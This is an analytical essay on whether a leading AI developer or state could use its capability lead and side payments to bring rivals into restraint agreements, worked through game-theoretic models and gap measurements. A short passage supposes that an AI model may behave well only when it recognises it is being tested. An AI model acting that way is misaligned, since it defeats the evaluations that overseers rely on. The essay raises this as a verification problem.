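# Using a lead in AI capability to bring rival developers into restraint agreements

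## What could an AI leader offer or withhold, and how far ahead is it?

A capability lead is how far one AI developer or country is ahead of the next in what its systems can do. People usually measure it in months. Competition over the lead pushes developers to build faster than their safety work can keep up, and in response some researchers and company heads have proposed that whoever is ahead use the lead to bargain. The leader would give a rival something it wants, and in return both would accept limits on how fast or in what way they build AI.

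In such a trade, the party ahead is the leader and a party behind it is a laggard. Either can be a company or a state. Their deal is a restraint agreement. It could include, among other limits, the rules that Dario Amodei proposes for US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wants independent evaluators inside AI companies and speed limits that stop AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving themselves.

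A side payment is money, technology or another benefit that one party gives another so that it will join an agreement. An outside option is what a party expects to get without an agreement, and leverage is the ability to get better terms because the other side would do worse without one. A long lead therefore does not by itself give a leader leverage. A leader a year ahead has little leverage over a laggard that expects to copy its work within weeks, but a leader only two months ahead may have a lot if the laggard cannot buy chips anywhere else. The bargaining range is the set of terms that both sides prefer to no agreement, and whether any such terms exist depends on both sides' outside options.

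### What a lead can supply

The most obvious way to use a lead is to share its benefits. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the US government could trade for cooperation on AI, gives the example of letting allied states use private, cutting-edge models under monitoring in exchange for steps at home to keep weaponized AI systems from spreading. Other possible offers include cash, power grids, disaster insurance, missile defence and a say in how developers test new models. The essay's precedent is the Marshall Plan, through which the United States paid for much of Western Europe's recovery after 1945 and gained firmer alliances and new markets. The parallel is loose because the countries that took Marshall money were not racing the United States to build a technology in which it led.

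A leader can also withhold an input that the laggard needs. Chinese firms could not lawfully import the most advanced American chips, but they could rent time on them in other countries. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, closed this gap in its rules (BIS, 2026). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips if they provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence.

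The effect was quick. Summarizing reporting by The Information, Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres abroad, and that it has scrapped a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. But withholding an input gives leverage only over a party that still wants it. Parekh also notes that Beijing has been blocking Nvidia imports and pressing companies to buy Chinese chips, which suggests that it would rather accept a shortage than stay dependent. An offer to restore access to Nvidia chips might therefore be worth less to Beijing than to Moonshot.

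A leader could also offer to join forces with a trailing rival, for instance by inviting the rival's best scientists into its own safety work. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made a similar offer in case it fell behind. In its 2018 charter, it promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it.

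Finally, a lead gives a developer time to slow down. A developer that is six months ahead can slow down for some of those months without falling behind, and it needs nobody's consent. Anthropic did something like this when it put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Slowing down first may also make it easier to ask others to follow, since the leader has already accepted some delay itself.

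These uses conflict with one another. Giving technology to a laggard shortens the lead, which leaves the leader less time to spare. If the leader pauses, its models become less distinctive and so less valuable as a side payment. Withholding chips protects the lead for now but gives the laggard a strong reason to build its own supply. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests a way to combine them: the United States could pay rivals and allies to help secure its lead, then use that security to slow down for safety research and testing. Rivals would have to believe that the slowdown would actually follow.

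### Sharing benefits and sharing power

A side payment's effect on the balance of power between the two parties matters a great deal. *Sharing the AI Windfall* uses the term "benefit-sharing" for sharing gains from AI without significantly altering that balance. Power-sharing is a transfer that does alter it, such as military technology or a say over what the most advanced models may do.

Much the same gift can be a benefit or a form of power, depending on the terms the leader sets. The leader can keep access to an AI model closer to a benefit by offering a narrow system for medicine instead of a general one, or a model one to three generations old instead of its newest. It can do the same by monitoring how the recipient uses the model, slowing it down, capping the number of copies, or keeping the model on its own computers so that it can cut off access at will. Handing over the model's weights,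 the file of numbers that makes it work, is closer to giving power because the leader cannot take them back. Similarly, a recipient gains less power from computing capacity if it may only run existing models than if it may train new ones. Even money can become a form of power if the sums are large enough and irrevocable.

The essay calls the distinction between sharing benefits and sharing power fuzzy, and it is, but it affects what a state would want in return for restraint. A state that gives up something modest might settle for benefits. If Washington wanted China to stop developing extremely advanced AI altogether, China would have to worry that the United States could later break its word, keep sole control of a very powerful technology and leave China with little to show for its restraint. Only a share in the power itself would address that fear. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that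 ordinary benefits might not be enough in that case, and that at a time of high tension China might even see a reason to attack American data centres before the gap became decisive.

The conditions that make an offer safe for the leader also make it a poor reward for the laggard. The leader risks little by granting access it can revoke at any time, but a laggard about to shut down its own programme will recognise that it could lose that access.

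### What the leader needs time for

An AI system is aligned when it tries to do what its developers intend. To verify that, developers would need reliable evidence that covers situations they never tested and cases where the system can tell that someone is watching. There is no agreed standard for how much evidence is enough. Amodei writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it to see what it is doing, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

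All of that takes time, and much of it has to wait until the new model exists, because results on last year's model may not carry over. A model may also behave well in a test either because it is aligned or because it recognizes the test, and telling the two apart takes slower work on the model's internals. If researchers find a fault, the developer has to retrain the model and check it again.

Meanwhile, the rival keeps developing its AI. Suppose, for illustration, that verification takes nine months and that the leader's catch-up time (how many months it could halt before its rival draws level) is four. If the leader halts until verification is finished, it will spend the last five months level with its rival or behind it, and the rival may have verified nothing. If it continues development, it will build its next system on one it does not yet understand. A restraint agreement is attractive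 to the leader because it could provide the five extra months needed to finish verification before the rival catches up.

### The margins in late 2026

In November 2026, Amodei said that the top American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reposted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). These figures are ceilings, so the typical gap could be much smaller.

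Benchmark scores are consistent with the first figure. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Three models from competing American companies all scored 53: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights and run it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far such models trail proprietary ones. He used a different Artificial Analysis index because it puts models from different periods on a common scale. For each open model, he found the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model reached its score. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337, which a Claude model had reached 93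 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the American side trails by about three months in this class of model.

A lag measured this way grows with time even if no developer releases anything new. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the other 29 days passed before Raschka made his calculation. Counting from the release of the weights also slightly overstates the lead, because Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October. But the lead could also be understated, since Raschka warns that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. A leader's real margin includes whatever it has not released, which its rivals can only estimate.

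Estimates of the gap depend on how it is measured. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index of model capability, estimates that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of roughly 4 to 6 months where the test questions were public but 8 to 10 months where they were private. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to public questions, intentionally or not. If so, the private benchmarks are the better guide to ability, and the public ones understate the gap.

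According to Parekh, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated in October that the best Chinese models were about three to six months behind the best American ones. They thought the gap could widen to nine months if they could no longer use distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic and OpenAI had begun policing distillation much more strictly in September.

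The gap in hardware is much larger. In an Epoch AI study, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They identified cooling equipment on satellite images, used the amount of heat it could remove to work out how much power the buildings could use, and combined this with chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site had the equivalent of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (90% range 36,000 to 141,000), or about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page projects 141,000 H100-equivalents for early 2028, roughly an eighth of what Colossus 2 already has. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei's total output of computing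 power to be about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

These numbers can't be converted into one another. Raschka's days describe models on the market, and Cottier and Bye's 7% compares the computing capacity of two sites, so neither measures how long catching up would take. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important question for anyone considering a slowdown is how the gap between the United States and China would change if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which rests on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and similar routes. A laggard that depends largely on the leader's outputs would slow down when the leader did, and would take longer to catch up than its lag in months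 suggests. The hardware figures also suggest that China would slow down, since a country so short of chips would struggle to keep up its recent pace alone. But if the laggard's capability is mostly homegrown, or if it can steal the leader's weights, the leader could halt for no longer than the measured gap, and perhaps less, before the laggard caught up.

### Companies and states

What a leader can offer or withhold depends on whether it is a company or a country. A company can sell or refuse access to its models, publish its safety methods, pool research with a rival, or set an example that others feel pressure to follow. Amodei says that when recruits tell the firms they turned down that a particular safety practice decided their choice, those firms almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks a company in the lead has more of this influence, but concedes that being in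 the lead also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic cannot pass laws, license chip exports or negotiate with Beijing, and he leaves legislation and coordination with China to governments. A state can do all of these things and can also offer aid or military protection. It can impose rules on its own companies, which no company can do to its competitors.

A leading company also has less time to slow down than a leading country does. An American company that halts on its own has only its lead of a few months over the next American company. The longer American lead over China can be used only if the US government imposes a slowdown or the leading companies slow down together. tilmanr and Schaeffer want American companies to slow down together even if no deal with China is possible.

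## When would both the leader and the laggard gain from a deal?

Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that even enemies should usually have a bargaining range, a set of deals that both prefer to war, because war is wasteful. Suppose two states are disputing $100, a war would cost each of them $20, and each has an even chance of winning. War is then worth $30 to each state, so both should prefer any split that gives each of them more than that. An AI race is also wasteful, mostly because the added danger makes it more likely that nobody gets the prize.

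### A worked example

Suppose that being first to build extremely powerful AI is worth 100. If both parties race, there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Agreeing on limits lowers that chance to 10%. If the race ends safely, the leader has a 75% chance of taking the whole prize and the laggard has a 25% chance. These numbers are illustrative.

Racing is worth 0.7 × 0.75 × 100 = 52.5 to the leader and 0.7 × 0.25 × 100 = 17.5 to the laggard, or 70 in total. A deal is worth 90, so it creates an extra 20 for the two to bargain over. The leader will want at least 52.5 of the 90. The laggard will want at least 17.5, which leaves at most 72.5 for the leader. Both therefore gain from a deal that gives the leader between about 58% and 81% of the total.

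An equal split is outside that range. It would give each side 45, which is far more than the laggard could expect from racing but 7.5 less than the leader could expect. The leader would turn it down even though the deal would cut the risk of catastrophe by two thirds.

More generally, let p be the leader's chance of winning, r the risk in a race and d the risk under a deal. The leader's minimum share is p(1 − r)/(1 − d), the laggard's is (1 − p)(1 − r)/(1 − d), and the width of the range is (r − d)/(1 − d). Because the width doesn't depend on p, a bigger lead does not make agreement impossible, but it moves the range in the leader's favour and so rules out some deals, including equal ones. With the risks above, a leader would accept an equal split only if its chance of winning were below about 64%. A leader with a 75% chance would accept one if racing carried a risk of 40% or more.

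The calculation assumes that neither side minds gambling. If both valued gains at their square root, so that 100 was only twice as good as 25, the leader would settle for about 34% and both would accept an equal split. A government that mainly wants to avoid defeat might think like this, though a company founder who wants to win whatever the odds probably wouldn't.

It also assumes that the two sides can divide the prize, but two rivals cannot both be first. Fearon's answer to such problems is that states can pay each other or link issues. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it, though the two countries still went to war. An AI leader could likewise stay first and pay the laggard out of the proceeds.

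The hardest number to estimate is p, because nobody knows how to convert a lead of four or eight months into a probability of winning. The top American companies are close enough that their odds against each other may be fairly even, and if so they could accept equal limits without anyone compensating anyone else. The American advantage in chips suggests that China's odds are worse than even, but we can only guess how much worse.

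### A treaty between equals

Some models of the AI race avoid this problem by assuming that the rivals start from the same position. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give two countries the same prospects and ask whether each will accelerate or proceed more carefully. If the expected gain from accelerating against a careful rival is larger than the shared cost of a catastrophe, each accelerates whatever the other does. If the cost is larger, both can stay careful, provided that each expects the other to. Because the two countries are identical, neither has a reason to pay the other.

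Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, keep the equal treaty but consider what happens when one side is ahead. They study a proposed second processor for AI chips that could prove to other states what a chip had computed or block forbidden computations. In an appendix, they model two powers that already have a treaty built on such chips and ask when one would secretly break it.

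In the model, the treaty is worth 1 to each side, winning the race safely is worth U(W), and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If one side catches the other cheating, it abandons the treaty too and both race. Cheating is therefore worth U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D), where P(doom) is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe and P(W|D) is the chance that a state wins if it is the first to defect. The treaty is stable as long as this value is less than 1.

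As an example, they set the value of winning, U(W), at 1.5 and P(doom) at 10%. The 1.5 is a compromise. U(W) would be between 2 and 10 if states valued territory and resources in proportion to their size, and close to 1 if states were content with what they had. The 10% is based on a 2023 survey in which the median of 2,778 machine-learning researchers gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The example uses a higher figure because it assumes a world without coordination. With these values, a state would cheat only if it thought it had more than a 74% chance of winning. If U(W) were 2, the cut-off would fall to 56%.

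Above some level of danger, even certain victory would not justify cheating. Aarne and Petrie put that level at 1/U(W), but this looks like a mistake, since their own inequality gives 1 − 1/U(W). With U(W) = 1.5, the correct level is about 33%, not 67%, so the treaty is more robust than they suggest.

A leader decides whether to join in the same way, but starts with a higher chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie write that a state with an 80% chance might still join, given plausible values for the other variables. With their example values it would not, because racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 and the treaty only 1. It would join if P(doom) were above about 17%. Otherwise, they suggest, the laggard could offer concessions.

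The concessions need not be large. The leader wants at least 0.08 more than an equal treaty gives it, and the laggard, for whom racing is worth only 0.27, could give up as much as 0.73. If winning is worth 2, the leader wants 0.44 more and the laggard could give up 0.64. This assumes that the leader gains as much from a concession as the laggard loses. The laggard could make these concessions by opening its markets or by accepting a lower cap on its computing power.

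Aarne and Petrie acknowledge one of the model's most important weaknesses, which is that it ignores that states would probably rather be conquered by other humans than destroyed by AI. Correcting this matters most to the laggard, which is more likely to lose. If losing safely were worth 0.3 instead of 0, racing would be worth 1.13 to the leader and 0.49 to the laggard. The leader would want a slightly larger concession, and the most the laggard would concede would fall from 0.73 to 0.51.

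### A moratorium that keeps the lead

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach almost the opposite result. They study a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. Each of two states, the frontrunner and the laggard, chooses once whether to race or pause. In their equations, the contest continues even when both pause, but with maximum safety. Each side has the same chance of winning as if both had raced, so the frontrunner keeps its advantage.

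If the laggard pauses, the frontrunner does better by pausing too when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P_lose − 1

The symbols have these meanings:

- C is the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. If C is 2, losing control is twice as bad as victory is good.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 − W, so W = 1 means that the winner takes everything.
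- s is the chance that a racing state's victory is safe. Roussel and colleagues use 0.85, a 15% risk of catastrophe. For a pausing state the chance is 1.
- P_lose is the frontrunner's chance of losing when both sides make the same choice, and P_win is its chance of winning. P_win equals 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the capability gap and σ is uncertainty about the technology.
- B is the boost from racing while the other side pauses, equal to (1 − s)/σ. With B = 1, racing multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 2.7.

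The laggard's condition is the same as the frontrunner's, with P_win in place of P_lose. If s = 0.85, W = 1, B = 1 and the frontrunner has an 80% chance of winning, the frontrunner's threshold is −0.16 and the laggard's is 2.37. B = 1 corresponds to σ = 0.15, halfway between the two values that Roussel and colleagues plot, 0.1 and 0.2. The laggard's threshold would be about 3.1 at σ = 0.1 and 1.8 at σ = 0.2, so it is high in all three cases.

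A negative threshold means that the frontrunner would pause even if a catastrophe did it no harm beyond the lost victory. Racing against a paused laggard would raise its chance of winning from 80% to about 92%, but 15% of those victories would end in catastrophe, so its chance of a safe victory would fall to 78%. For the laggard, racing would raise the chance of winning from 20% to 40%, and the chance of a safe victory to 34%. It would pause only if it thought a catastrophe was more than twice as bad as victory is good.

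Roussel and colleagues also work out when a state would pause even if its rival were racing. With the same inputs, the frontrunner would do so if C were above 0.95, and the laggard only if C were above 6.79. If C is below 0.95, both sides race. Between 0.95 and 2.37, the frontrunner pauses alone and the laggard races to overtake it, an outcome they name Subversion. Above 2.37, both pause. Trust matters more when the two sides are closer together. At even odds, if C is between about 1.1 and 3.9, each side will do what it expects the other to do.

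The model has no side payments, but its payoffs show how large one would need to be. When C is 1, the two states are in the Subversion zone. The laggard expects 0.20 from pausing and about 0.28 from racing while the frontrunner pauses, so a transfer worth slightly more than 0.08 of a safe victory would persuade it to pause. That would raise the frontrunner's prospects from 0.53 to 0.80, so it could give up as much as 0.27 in return without being worse off. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reports a similar result from an earlier model by Stafford and Trager, in which a leader that isn't too close to its rival gains by sharing some technology in exchange for the rival leaving the race.

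### Who has to pay whom

The two models disagree about who has to pay largely because they assume different deals. An equal treaty erases the lead, so the leader gives something up and will want compensation from the laggard. A moratorium that freezes the lead asks the laggard to give up its chance of overtaking, so the laggard is the one that will want compensation. The worked example from earlier shows how much depends on this:

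| Outcome | Worth to the leader | Worth to the laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 52.5 | 17.5 |
| Deal that erases the lead (equal split) | 45 | 45 |
| Deal that freezes the lead (75% to 25%) | 67.5 | 22.5 |
| Neither side ever builds it | 0 | 0 |

If a pause freezes the lead, both sides do better than in a race, and neither has to be paid to sign. The laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model holds out because it would do better still by cheating, which means racing while the leader is still paused. The leader would therefore be paying for continued compliance, and the amount depends on how quickly it would notice cheating and respond. If it could respond at once, cheating would get the laggard no more than a joint race. That is worth at most 0.17 to the laggard, against 0.20 for the pause, so the leader would not need to pay anything. If detection is slow, the leader will have to pay,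 and it would be wise to do so in instalments that it can stop.

Aarne and Petrie assume that a cheated state responds, so the models differ on this as well as on what happens to the lead. The rule about what each side gives up is sound, but neither model tests it on its own.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that laggards feel this temptation. Players in a game of uncertain length could move faster by taking risks, and falling behind made them more likely to do so. However, the risk fell on the player who took it, while an AI catastrophe would also harm the rival. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how states would act when the danger is shared.

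A permanent ban again makes the leader more likely to hold out, since it has more to lose if nobody ever wins. A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, models a mutual pause of this kind and argues that a 10% risk of doom is enough to make it stable if doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good. According to the post's notes, a side with better odds can still prefer a race when the risk is low. If the leader has a 75% chance of winning, and losing is as bad as winning is good, it would prefer a race to a ban whenever the risk was below about 5%, while the laggard would prefer the ban at any level of risk.

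The two sides would probably argue over the type of deal before its terms. Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to favour what they call a sovereignty guarantee, under which the leader would continue to develop AI but promise not to threaten other states' security, for instance by building something that undermines their nuclear deterrents. Lagging states may prefer a balance-of-power guarantee, which would stop anyone from getting too far ahead, perhaps through caps on computing power or an obligation to share the best models. Aarne and Petrie consider both ideas radical and speculative. A sovereignty guarantee would be especially hard to verify, because in the long run inspectors might have to monitor a state's entire research system.

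### If the two sides disagree about the danger

Suppose now that the two sides in the worked example disagree about the risks. The leader thinks the risk is 10% with or without a deal, while the laggard still puts the risk of a race at 30%. The leader then needs at least 75% of the deal's value, and the laggard will let it have up to 81%. A deal is therefore possible when only one side fears a race more than a deal, provided that side accepts a smaller share. If only the laggard sees no extra danger in a race, the range of possible deals is wider, because the laggard needs 25% and the leader needs 58%. The leader's view of the danger affects the range three times as much as the laggard's, because the leader expects three times as much from a race. If neither side thinks racing is more dangerous, they have nothing to gain from a deal.

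This is more hopeful than the conclusion of Abraham and colleagues, who think incentives will favour acceleration until the rivals have common knowledge of the global risks. The countries in their analysis share a single view of the danger and cannot pay each other. Side payments make a shared view less important.

They also give each side a reason to hide its view. A party that admits it is afraid reveals that it would concede more, and a laggard can get more by seeming reckless. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a laggard that convinced the leader that it would lose nothing in a catastrophe except the victory could ask for 0.14 of a victory instead of 0.08. What governments say about AI risk is therefore weak evidence of what they would accept.

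Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and cite open letters, American opinion polls, the Biden administration's 2023 executive order and the international summits that followed. If China is the laggard, the result depends on how Chinese leaders weigh a catastrophe against victory, which none of this evidence measures.

### If one side knows something the other doesn't

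Disagreement about who would win can eliminate the bargaining range. In Fearon's $100 example, if each state is sure that it would win the war, each expects $80 from fighting and no split can satisfy both. In the AI example, a deal can survive more disagreement because racing is so dangerous. The leader thinks it has a 75% chance of winning, and a deal remains possible until the laggard thinks its own chance is more than about 54%. Their combined overconfidence can therefore reach almost 29 percentage points before the range disappears.

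Fearon argues that rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement must come from something only one of them knows. Telling each other may not resolve it, because both have an incentive to misrepresent their strength to get better terms. AI developers have plenty to conceal, including unreleased models and new training methods. A leader with a strong secret model could end the doubt by demonstrating it, but the laggard would then learn what is possible and perhaps get a hint of how to do it. A laggard whose secret models are weak would rather leave the leader uncertain about them.

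According to Powell (2006), private information usually leaves a state with a trade-off between risk and return, because a larger offer is more likely to be accepted but leaves the state with less. Suppose that the leader can make one final offer and doesn't know whether the laggard is weak, with a 25% chance of winning the race, or strong, with a 50% chance. An offer of 35 would satisfy either type of laggard and leave the leader with 55. An offer of 17.5 would leave the leader with 72.5 if the laggard is weak, but a strong laggard would refuse it, and the leader could then expect only 35 from the race. The low offer has the higher expected return as long as the leader thinks there is less than a 47% chance that the laggard is strong. A rational leader could therefore accept almost an even chance of a race, even though some deal would leave both sides better off than racing.

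In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) treat miscalculation as a serious danger. Kreps thinks the main threat to stability is a long period in which states cannot tell what their rivals have. Mueller, another contributor, writes that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also find that hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder to sustain.

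Roussel and colleagues suspect that a moratorium would be stable in more cases if neither side knew the size of the gap, in line with an earlier race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. This may be compatible with Fearon's view, because the problem he describes arises only when one side knows more than the other. If neither side knows who is ahead, both should put the odds near even, and an equal split becomes acceptable. But the leader is unlikely to be that ignorant, because a company knows what its own unreleased models can do and can download or buy access to much of what its rivals have.

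### If there are more than two parties

Adding a second laggard to the example could make the three parties' chances of winning 60%, 25% and 15%. Racing would then be worth 42, 17.5 and 10.5 to them, or 70 in total, and a deal would still be worth 90. The gain from a deal is still 20, but it is harder to share out. If the deal needs all three signatures, each party can threaten to walk away unless it gets most of the gain, and if two of them do this the deal fails.

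The other two could go ahead without the smallest party, but that would make staying out more attractive to it. Suppose it would win 30% of the time against two restrained rivals, with a 20% risk of catastrophe. Staying out would then be worth 24 to it, more than twice what it could expect if everyone raced. Having the limits take effect only once all three have signed would remove this temptation, but would also give each of them a veto. Roussel and colleagues also expect a moratorium to be rational in fewer cases with more players.

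Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more optimistic about races with many companies. A footnote in *Racing to Ruin* extends their result that rivals stop at a definite point to any number of companies. But this requires that every company sees immediately when another stops, and that all of them know the others are rational. If they doubt each other's rationality enough, even two companies may never stop.

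Vetoes can also cause trouble after everyone has signed. In one of Aarne and Petrie's schemes, chips enforce the treaty's rules themselves and shut down unless the member states regularly approve an update. Any state whose approval is necessary could withhold it until the others made concessions. If three blocs decided by majority, two of them could withhold approval to force concessions from the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a single member extend the existing rules when the others cannot agree on new ones. But then a state could publicly approve stricter rules, secretly extend the old ones and keep using them in some of its own data centres.

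## Should a leader offer a deal early or wait?

So far, the leader's chance of winning has been fixed at 75%. In practice, leads grow and shrink, and the terms both sides will accept change with them. A leader whose lead is shrinking has a reason to settle early, while it can still ask for a lot. But the laggard has a reason to wait, or to sign now and demand better terms once it has caught up.

Fearon calls this a commitment problem, meaning the parties fail to agree because one of them will later have both the power and the motive to break or reopen the deal. Even if both know exactly what the other wants and prefer a deal to a war, they may still go to war because neither can rely on the other's promises.

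One of Fearon's examples is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia could have promised not to press Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, too hard in the Balkans. But a stronger Russia would have had no reason to keep that promise, and Austria would have faced a more aggressive Russian policy. A declining state may fight even if it never expects its rival to attack, because it expects the peace it would get later to be worse than what it could win by fighting now. Fearon doubts that this fear alone caused the First World War, but he thinks it made Germany much more willing to risk war.

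### How far can a lead shrink before a deal fails?

Suppose the leader in the worked example slows down under an agreement and the laggard uses the time to catch up. If they went back to racing a year later, the leader's chance of winning would be 55%. The table shows how the terms change with the leader's chances if the risk of catastrophe stays at 30% in a race and 10% under a deal.

| Leader's chance of winning | Racing is worth, to the leader | Racing is worth, to the laggard | Leader's share in a deal that suits both |
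|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 32.2 | 37.8 | 36–58% |
| 55% | 38.5 | 31.5 | 43–65% |
| 75% | 52.5 | 17.5 | 58–81% |
| 95% | 66.5 | 3.5 | 74–96% |

If the two had agreed that the leader would get 70%, the laggard would get 27 of the 90. The laggard would prefer this to racing if it expected 17.5 from a race, but not once it expected 31.5. It would then demand new terms, and the leader would do better to accept them than to race.

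The leader can foresee this and still make a deal. Any leader's share between 58% and 65% suits both sides today and would still suit both a year later. At 62%, the leader gets about 56 and the laggard about 34, and neither would gain by going back to the race. A leader that expects to lose ground may therefore do better to ask for less than it could get today.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when no such terms exist. Bargaining fails if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the amount by which a deal is worth more than what the two sides could secure on their own. If party 1 is the one gaining power, the condition for failure is

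δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Here M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what each party could secure at time t by fighting, or in this case by racing. B is the total value of what they have to divide, and δ, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the weight they give to the next period compared with this one.

The reasoning behind the condition is that party 1 has to offer its declining rival at least as much as the rival could secure by acting now. But party 1 can credibly offer only a limited amount, because nobody would believe its promise to accept less in future than it could then take by force. If that limit is below what the rival could secure now, the rival acts now.

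In the example, the laggard is gaining power. If both sides care about the future as much as the present (δ = 1), a deal can survive because the shift (31.5 − 17.5 = 14) is smaller than the surplus (90 − 70 = 20). The deal would fail if the leader's chance of winning were going to fall below about 46%. At 46%, the largest share the leader could get later is about 58%, which is no better than racing now.

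If r is the risk in a race and d is the risk under a deal, the largest fall that still allows a deal is (r − d)/(1 − r), or about 29 percentage points here. If the risk in a race were 20% instead of 30%, the limit would be only 12.5 points, and the fall from 75% to 55% would prevent a deal. The more dangerous both sides think a race is, the more a lead can shrink without preventing an agreement.

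How quickly the lead shrinks also matters, though less than Powell's model suggests. In the model, the parties divide a stream of benefits, so a leader in slow decline can take most of the early benefits and accept less later. Revenue from AI models is such a stream. But if most of the value comes from being first to build extremely powerful AI, the leader can collect little before then. It has to compare racing now with the share it will end up with, and a gradual decline is nearly as damaging as a sudden one.

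A deal can also fail before the shift reaches Powell's limit. Suppose the laggard could push the leader down to its minimum of 38.5 after catching up. The leader would do better to race now, for 52.5, unless it received at least 14 in advance or something bound the laggard to fairer terms. A laggard that expected to end up with 51.5 could concede 14 up front. A leader with a shrinking lead should therefore try to get concessions early.

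Side payments raise a related problem if they themselves change the balance of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands that he seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, in large part because the Finns thought he would use the advantage to demand more. The Winter War followed. Powell reports Fearon's later finding that a series of concessions need not lead to war as long as each one changes the balance only slightly. A sudden shift can lead to war, but it has to be large if the sides would lose a lot by fighting. In the worked example, it would again have to be about 29 points. Monthly shipments of chips are unlikely to shift the odds that much at once, but handing over the weights of a leading model might.

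### When the lead is growing

If the leader's chance of winning were going to rise from 75% to 95%, the leader would be the one to reopen the deal, because its 70% share is worth 63 and it could then expect 66.5 from racing. The laggard, which had been getting 27, could keep at most 23.5, and a leader that bargained hard could push it towards 3.5. A laggard that foresaw this might prefer to act before its own chance of winning fell.

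By Powell's condition, this laggard should still accept a deal. Even if the leader became certain to win, it could credibly leave the laggard 20, and racing now is worth only 17.5. A laggard that starts closer has more to lose. If the leader's chance were about to rise from 60% to 90%, the laggard could get 28 by racing now, and the leader could later promise it no more than 27. Preventive action is therefore most tempting when the race is close but the leader is about to pull away. This is worrying in late 2026, when the best American and Chinese models are months apart but the American advantage in chips is many times larger. If chips decide the race, the lead in models may be about to widen.

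A laggard could go beyond racing harder and attack the leader. Mueller, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, considers attacks on data centres, chip factories, power supplies and the models themselves, as well as threats against researchers and investors. A state could use missiles, or it could use cyberattacks or sabotage that are hard to trace, which would make the threat of retaliation a weaker deterrent. Mueller notes that a leader might also attack to preserve its advantage.

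He also gives a reason to doubt that China would do any of this. Beijing might be content to let American companies get there first, then copy what they did and use the technology more effectively. An attack would then destroy the research China hoped to exploit, so espionage would make more sense.

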